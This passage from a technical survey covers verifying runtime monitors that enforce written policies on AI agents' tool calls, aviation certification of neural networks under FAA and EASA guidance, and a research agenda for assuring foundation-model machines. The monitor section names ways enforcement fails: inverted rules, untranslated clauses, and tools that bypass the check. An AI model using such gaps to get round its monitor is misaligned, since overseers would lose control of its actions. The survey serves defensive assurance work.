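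Simple checks catch these faults without a theorem prover or a second model. For each condition, the compiler lists the tools that can make it true and removes them from the set of tools that the condition blocks. The compiler also rejects any rule that no available tool can satisfy, or that reads an argument the tool doesn't have.

A rule can pass all these checks and still mean the opposite of the policy. One telecom policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by testing the rule on records of an unchecked agent's work. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

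Kekatos and colleagues found a similar fault by using generated test cases. Their code looked up the authority to share a record using one name when the agent opened a data feed and another when it sent the record directly, so it refused all 33 legitimate feeds in the test. Their hand-written tests had missed this because the only one that opened a feed involved no authority.

Replaying successful work reveals rules that block too much, but not rules that are missing. In Yu and colleagues' retail tasks, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two policy clauses that the compiler had never translated into rules. To find such gaps, someone has to compare the rules with the policy clause by clause.

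Sankar and colleagues went further than the others in verifying the monitor itself. They wrote it in the proof assistant Lean and proved that it allows a call only if the call satisfies the logical meaning of the rules. If the monitor can't evaluate a predicate because data are missing, it blocks the call. The proof assumes that the data are accurate and that every consequential tool call passes through the monitor. The second assumption can fail by accident. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could store a record without triggering the check on its location, and they now test every tool that can store a record.

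The Lean proof also takes the finished rules as given. A language model drafted them from the written policy and people corrected them, but the proof can't reveal a mistake that both missed. The proof doesn't check whether the customer confirmed an action, either. In the experiments, another language model judged this from the conversation, and it sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly.

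## Field tests, systems in use and certification

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and benchmarks, and even DeRAN's trial with real phones took place indoors. Before a neural network can help to fly an airliner, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that the evidence is good enough. Regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to set out their requirements, so engineers can now check safety nets, monitors and proofs against them.

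### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved a way of certifying one small neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the project. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needed far more computation.

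Collins deliberately chose a function that could do little harm. Aviation engineers grade each function by what its failure could cause, from level A (a catastrophe) to level E (no effect on safety). This one is level D, because the network only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

Collins sent the FAA a description of the network, its intended operating conditions, and its training data and procedure, along with test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document that settles new questions for a particular project. The agreement covers how to show compliance, not how well the function performs in service. This account comes from Cofer, who works for Collins, so it is not independent.

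In this project, safety depends on the pilot rather than a shield. Like the collision-avoidance networks, this network replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input they want to test.

The evidence is thinner for more critical functions. Christensen and colleagues cite projects, including a classifier for runway signs, that fitted machine learning into conventional development processes up to level C. They consider the standard methods insufficient above that level.

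### Where conventional software testing breaks down

Developers of conventional flight software trace each piece of code to a requirement. They also measure coverage, the share of the code their tests have run, because code that never ran in a test may contain an undetected fault. A neural network's parameters don't correspond to individual requirements, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that coverage is also meaningless for networks. Every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. Counting the units each test strongly activates is not a reliable substitute. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* cites studies in which higher coverage of this kind did not necessarily reveal more faults.

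Test coverage is still meaningful for a rule-based copy of a neural network. VIPER's decision tree for Atari Pong has 385 leaves, each representing one rule. Each input reaches only one leaf, so testers need at least 385 inputs to cover the tree. Full coverage would show that they had tried every rule, but not that every rule was correct.

### What the European guidance asks for

The FAA works from individual applications towards general rules, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance. Issue 02 of EASA's main document, a concept paper, appeared in March 2024 and covers systems that assist people (level 1) and systems that act together with people under human oversight (level 2). It consists of objectives, each with "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence that EASA expects to accept. The paper is not law, but EASA can apply its objectives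 to a particular project through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

EASA will at first accept no machine learning in items at level A or B. Below those levels, it will accept supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples with known answers, but it will accept unsupervised learning, which uses no such answers, only at level D. The network must also stop learning before it enters service, so EASA would reject a network that learns in flight even though a shield's proof would cover it.

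According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower a network's assurance level just because the network is part of a larger system. Adding a shield or a fallback controller therefore doesn't automatically reduce the evidence that engineers must supply about the network.

Two groups of objectives matter most for the methods in this report. The first concerns generalisation, which is how well a network performs on inputs it did not see in training. EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation. In Objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and in LM-14 it asks them to verify those bounds with test data.

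The concept paper gives a bound from statistical learning theory. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

gap < √((*d* log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/δ)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. Suppose *d* is 10,000 and δ is 5%. With a million examples, the bound is 23 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless applicants have an unreasonable amount of data.

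A separate test set gives a better bound, because *d* no longer matters. By a standard inequality, about 18,500 independent test examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For a system that gives advice every second, however, a difference of one point could mean 36 more wrong advisories per hour than expected from the tests.

The other group concerns requirements-based verification. Under Objective LM-10, applicants are to check the trained network against its requirements, and under IMP-11 they are to repeat this check on the version installed in the aircraft system. EASA expects applicants to test the requirements and then show that the tests cover all of them.

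Proofs can help with some objectives. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness, but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. VerSAILLE and the box-by-box comparison by Damour and colleagues go beyond local checks, though only for small networks with few inputs. EASA also expects that applicants will need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that converting a trained network for the aircraft's computer has not damaged its properties. Rounding, for example, could damage them.

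In the concept paper, EASA also asks for several runtime monitors to check that the inputs stay within the conditions for which the applicant has shown good performance, that the outputs stay within their specified limits, and that the network's confidence is high enough. Checking the range of each input is simple. Checking the inputs' distribution, which EASA also wants, is harder because a combination of ordinary values can still be unlike anything in the training data.

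Applicants must also explain the network to developers and investigators, partly to support the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues list rule extraction as one possible technique, but a rule-based copy of the network is weak evidence for that claim.

### Whether safety nets comply by construction

Christensen and colleagues state that a safety net, which stores the correct advice wherever the network is wrong, meets 11 objectives from Issue 02 by construction. They argue that nothing remains to estimate because they have run the network on every entry in the lookup table and corrected every error. The accompanying table compares the main objectives with what this check provides.

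| Objective | What EASA expects | What the check of every entry supplies |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14: generalisation | A bound on the gap, and test evidence for it | A gap of zero at the grid points |
| LM-09: performance | Results on a test set | An exact count of the network's errors |
| LM-10: requirements, trained network | Tests that cover every requirement | Agreement with the table at every grid point |
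| LM-12: stability | Tests with disturbed inputs, such as sensor noise | The correct advice at each grid point |
| LM-13: robustness | Extreme cases, inputs outside the intended conditions, and adversarial cases | All extreme cases on the grid |
| IMP-11: requirements, installed system | Tests on the aircraft's computer and with the real sensors | The same agreement, on a workstation |

The claim is strongest for LM-10, but largely because of how Christensen and colleagues word the requirement. They require the system to agree with the table at every grid point, and they build it to do so. This may not be the right requirement, because the safety net rounds where the original ACAS X interpolates, and the ACAS Xu tables themselves violate some proposed safety properties.

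The zero gap for LM-04 has the same limit. The system makes no errors in operation if engineers define an error as a departure from the table entry at the nearest grid point. But the check doesn't bound how often the system's advice differs from the original system's between grid points. The boxes of Damour and colleagues come closer to guaranteeing the original advice, but they don't guarantee it either.

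EASA's wording on test data is a smaller obstacle. For safety-related applications, EASA expects the test set to share no data point with the training set, whereas Christensen and colleagues use the whole table for both. EASA's exception for networks that imitate a more detailed model concerns where the data come from and doesn't mention overlap. A separate test set is meant to estimate performance on unseen inputs, and the grid has none because the network is trained on the whole table. The applicant would have to make this argument, but a regulator could reasonably accept it.

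The safety net's stability is less certain. In the earlier example of an approaching intruder, its advice switches from "clear of conflict" to "weak left" at 44,000 feet. A sensor error of 200 feet, such as a reading of 43,900 feet instead of 44,100, can therefore change the advice. The original system has a switching point too, so the safety net may be no worse. But checking each grid point separately does not show how often noisy readings would make the advice switch back and forth, which is the kind of effect EASA wants applicants to examine.

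Christensen and colleagues rely on a range check for inputs outside the grid and leave the response to the rest of the aircraft system. HCAS, their horizontal system, fixes both aircraft's speeds, so a strict range check would reject almost every real encounter.

The gap in IMP-11 would be easier to close. EASA expects tests on the target computer and then with the connected sensors, while Christensen and colleagues used a workstation with a 13th-generation Intel processor and a powerful graphics card. On the processor alone, the vertical system took 46 microseconds per input, so testing all 36.5 million entries would take about 28 minutes, or two days on a flight computer 100 times slower. A full-size ACAS Xu table would take longer. At the horizontal system's 20 microseconds per input, the 1.2 billion states of one subsystem would take nearly seven hours on the workstation and 28 days on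 the slower computer, although several computers could share the work. The tests with sensors would still have to be done separately.

The caption of Christensen and colleagues' table describes the objectives as "fulfilled or partially addressed", which is more cautious than their conclusion and more accurate. The exhaustive check has the advantage of replacing a statistical estimate with an exact result, but it covers only the properties that engineers can check on the grid.

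The proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper would change the argument slightly. Christensen and colleagues say it splits LM-04 into one objective that applicants address before testing and another that they address afterwards. The exhaustive check fits the later objective, but the researchers do not claim that it meets the earlier one, for which the theoretical bounds are still too loose. The requirements-based objectives stay almost the same.

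Even full compliance might not be enough to certify a collision-avoidance network. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong ACAS X advisory could lead to a catastrophe, which suggests an assurance level of A or B. EASA doesn't yet accept machine learning at those levels.

### Aviation standards in preparation

Industry is writing a more detailed standard with regulators. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that publish aviation standards, formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its main document is ED-324 in EUROCAE's numbering and ARP6983 in SAE's, though some papers still call it AS6983.

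SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, described a draft standard that had received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December.

EASA's guidance is also changing. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on the proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a formal proposal, in response to the European Union's AI Act, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI.

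| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | Machine learning that assists or cooperates with people |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of 10 November 2025 | Detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Proposal of 3 June 2026, comment period over | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
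| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, fixed before use, up to level C |
| Report on reinforcement learning for ED-324 | Draft, due 30 June 2027 | What the standard would need to add |

The first issue of ED-324, as SAE International and EUROCAE described it in 2025, will not cover reinforcement learning, which the committee plans to include in a second issue. This excludes much of the work on shields and control policies, because most of the shielded agents use reinforcement learning. The collision-avoidance networks use supervised learning, but they probably exceed the first issue's limit of level C. Networks like the altitude adviser and the runway-sign classifier would fit the scope.

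*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA was moving toward requirements for particular domains. At the time, developers were in Cologne showing AI systems for cockpits, safety work and certification. Such demonstrations show which systems developers hope to certify, but they are not evidence of regulatory approval.

### An agenda for assuring the whole system

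The draft aviation standard covers networks that stay fixed after training. Cars, drones and robots increasingly use foundation models, large general-purpose networks such as language and vision-language models, which their makers may update often. In October 2026, after a seminar in Japan's Shonan series of research meetings, 14 researchers published *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for testing and verifying such machines. It doesn't report a test of the complete design.

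The researchers argue that engineers can build a case for a machine's safety without verifying the foundation model. They propose dividing the machine into components with explicit contracts, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

In the cruise controller, the perception network's contract might be that in daylight its estimate of the gap is within 1 metre of the true value. The braking controller's contract might be that the gap never falls below 5 metres, provided the estimate is within 2 metres of the true value. In daylight, the perception guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption, so the system meets the 5-metre specification. If the carmaker installs a new perception network accurate to 1.5 metres, engineers have to check only the new network's contract. If the new network is accurate only to 3 metres, the contracts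 no longer guarantee the specification, even though the controller still meets its contract.

While the car drives, a runtime monitor checks the assumptions, and a Simplex system switches to a simple verified controller if they stop holding. At dusk, for example, that controller could slow the car down. The monitor can measure the light, but it can't measure the error in the estimated gap without another way of knowing the true gap. It also can't check properties that depend on future events or take too long to compute.

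Engineers have to determine some thresholds by testing because they cannot derive them logically. For example, they might measure how dark it can get before the perception network becomes unreliable, and set the monitor accordingly. The researchers stress that this threshold is still an empirical finding, even if a proof covers the program that applies it. They also warn against combining proofs, test results and field data into a single confidence score.

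Some researchers see a role for language models in writing specifications and tests, provided that an independent tool checks the results. They describe TARGET, which turns traffic laws into a structured language, checks the result, and generates driving scenarios from it, and SAFE, which does the same with accident reports. EASA applies a similar principle to AI-based tools in aviation. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check.

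The agenda lists four gaps, the first of which is the specification. "Maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone decides what to assume about speed, weather and other drivers. Language models can propose a formula, but a well-formed formula may still misrepresent the rule, as some of the translations in NOMOS did. The researchers want every formula to remain traceable to its source, so that people can find the tests and monitors that depend on it.

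Another gap arises when symbols don't match the physical world. The researchers want perception networks to output evidence and uncertainty along with each symbol, but they accept that engineers will still have to test the link between a symbol and the world where nobody can prove it.

It is also unclear how to combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose tests show that the perception network meets its contract on 99.9% of drives, and that the light monitor works on 99%. If the proof about the controller depends on both, it applies to at least 98.9% of drives, since at most 1.1% involve a failure of either component. But this calculation is valid only if both figures describe the same driving conditions, which they would not if the perception tests took place in summer and the monitor tests in winter. The researchers call for a theory for tracking such assumptions and identifying which evidence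 engineers must renew when one component changes.

The fourth gap is certification after the machine enters service. A certificate based on one version of a model may not cover the next, and new surroundings can invalidate old test results even if no accident occurs. One proposal is a safety case that engineers keep updating, in which field data can support or overturn earlier claims. Operators would also need to know why the fallback controller took over and which assumption had failed.

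They recommend starting with tasks whose results a program can check, such as translating code or verifying a small component that guards a larger one. Later stages would combine contracts across a whole machine and then certify its behaviour in operation. Proofs about unrestricted foundation models would come last. They also want new benchmarks, because competitions such as VNN-COMP test network verifiers but not yet whether contracts, monitors and fallback controllers keep a complete machine safe.
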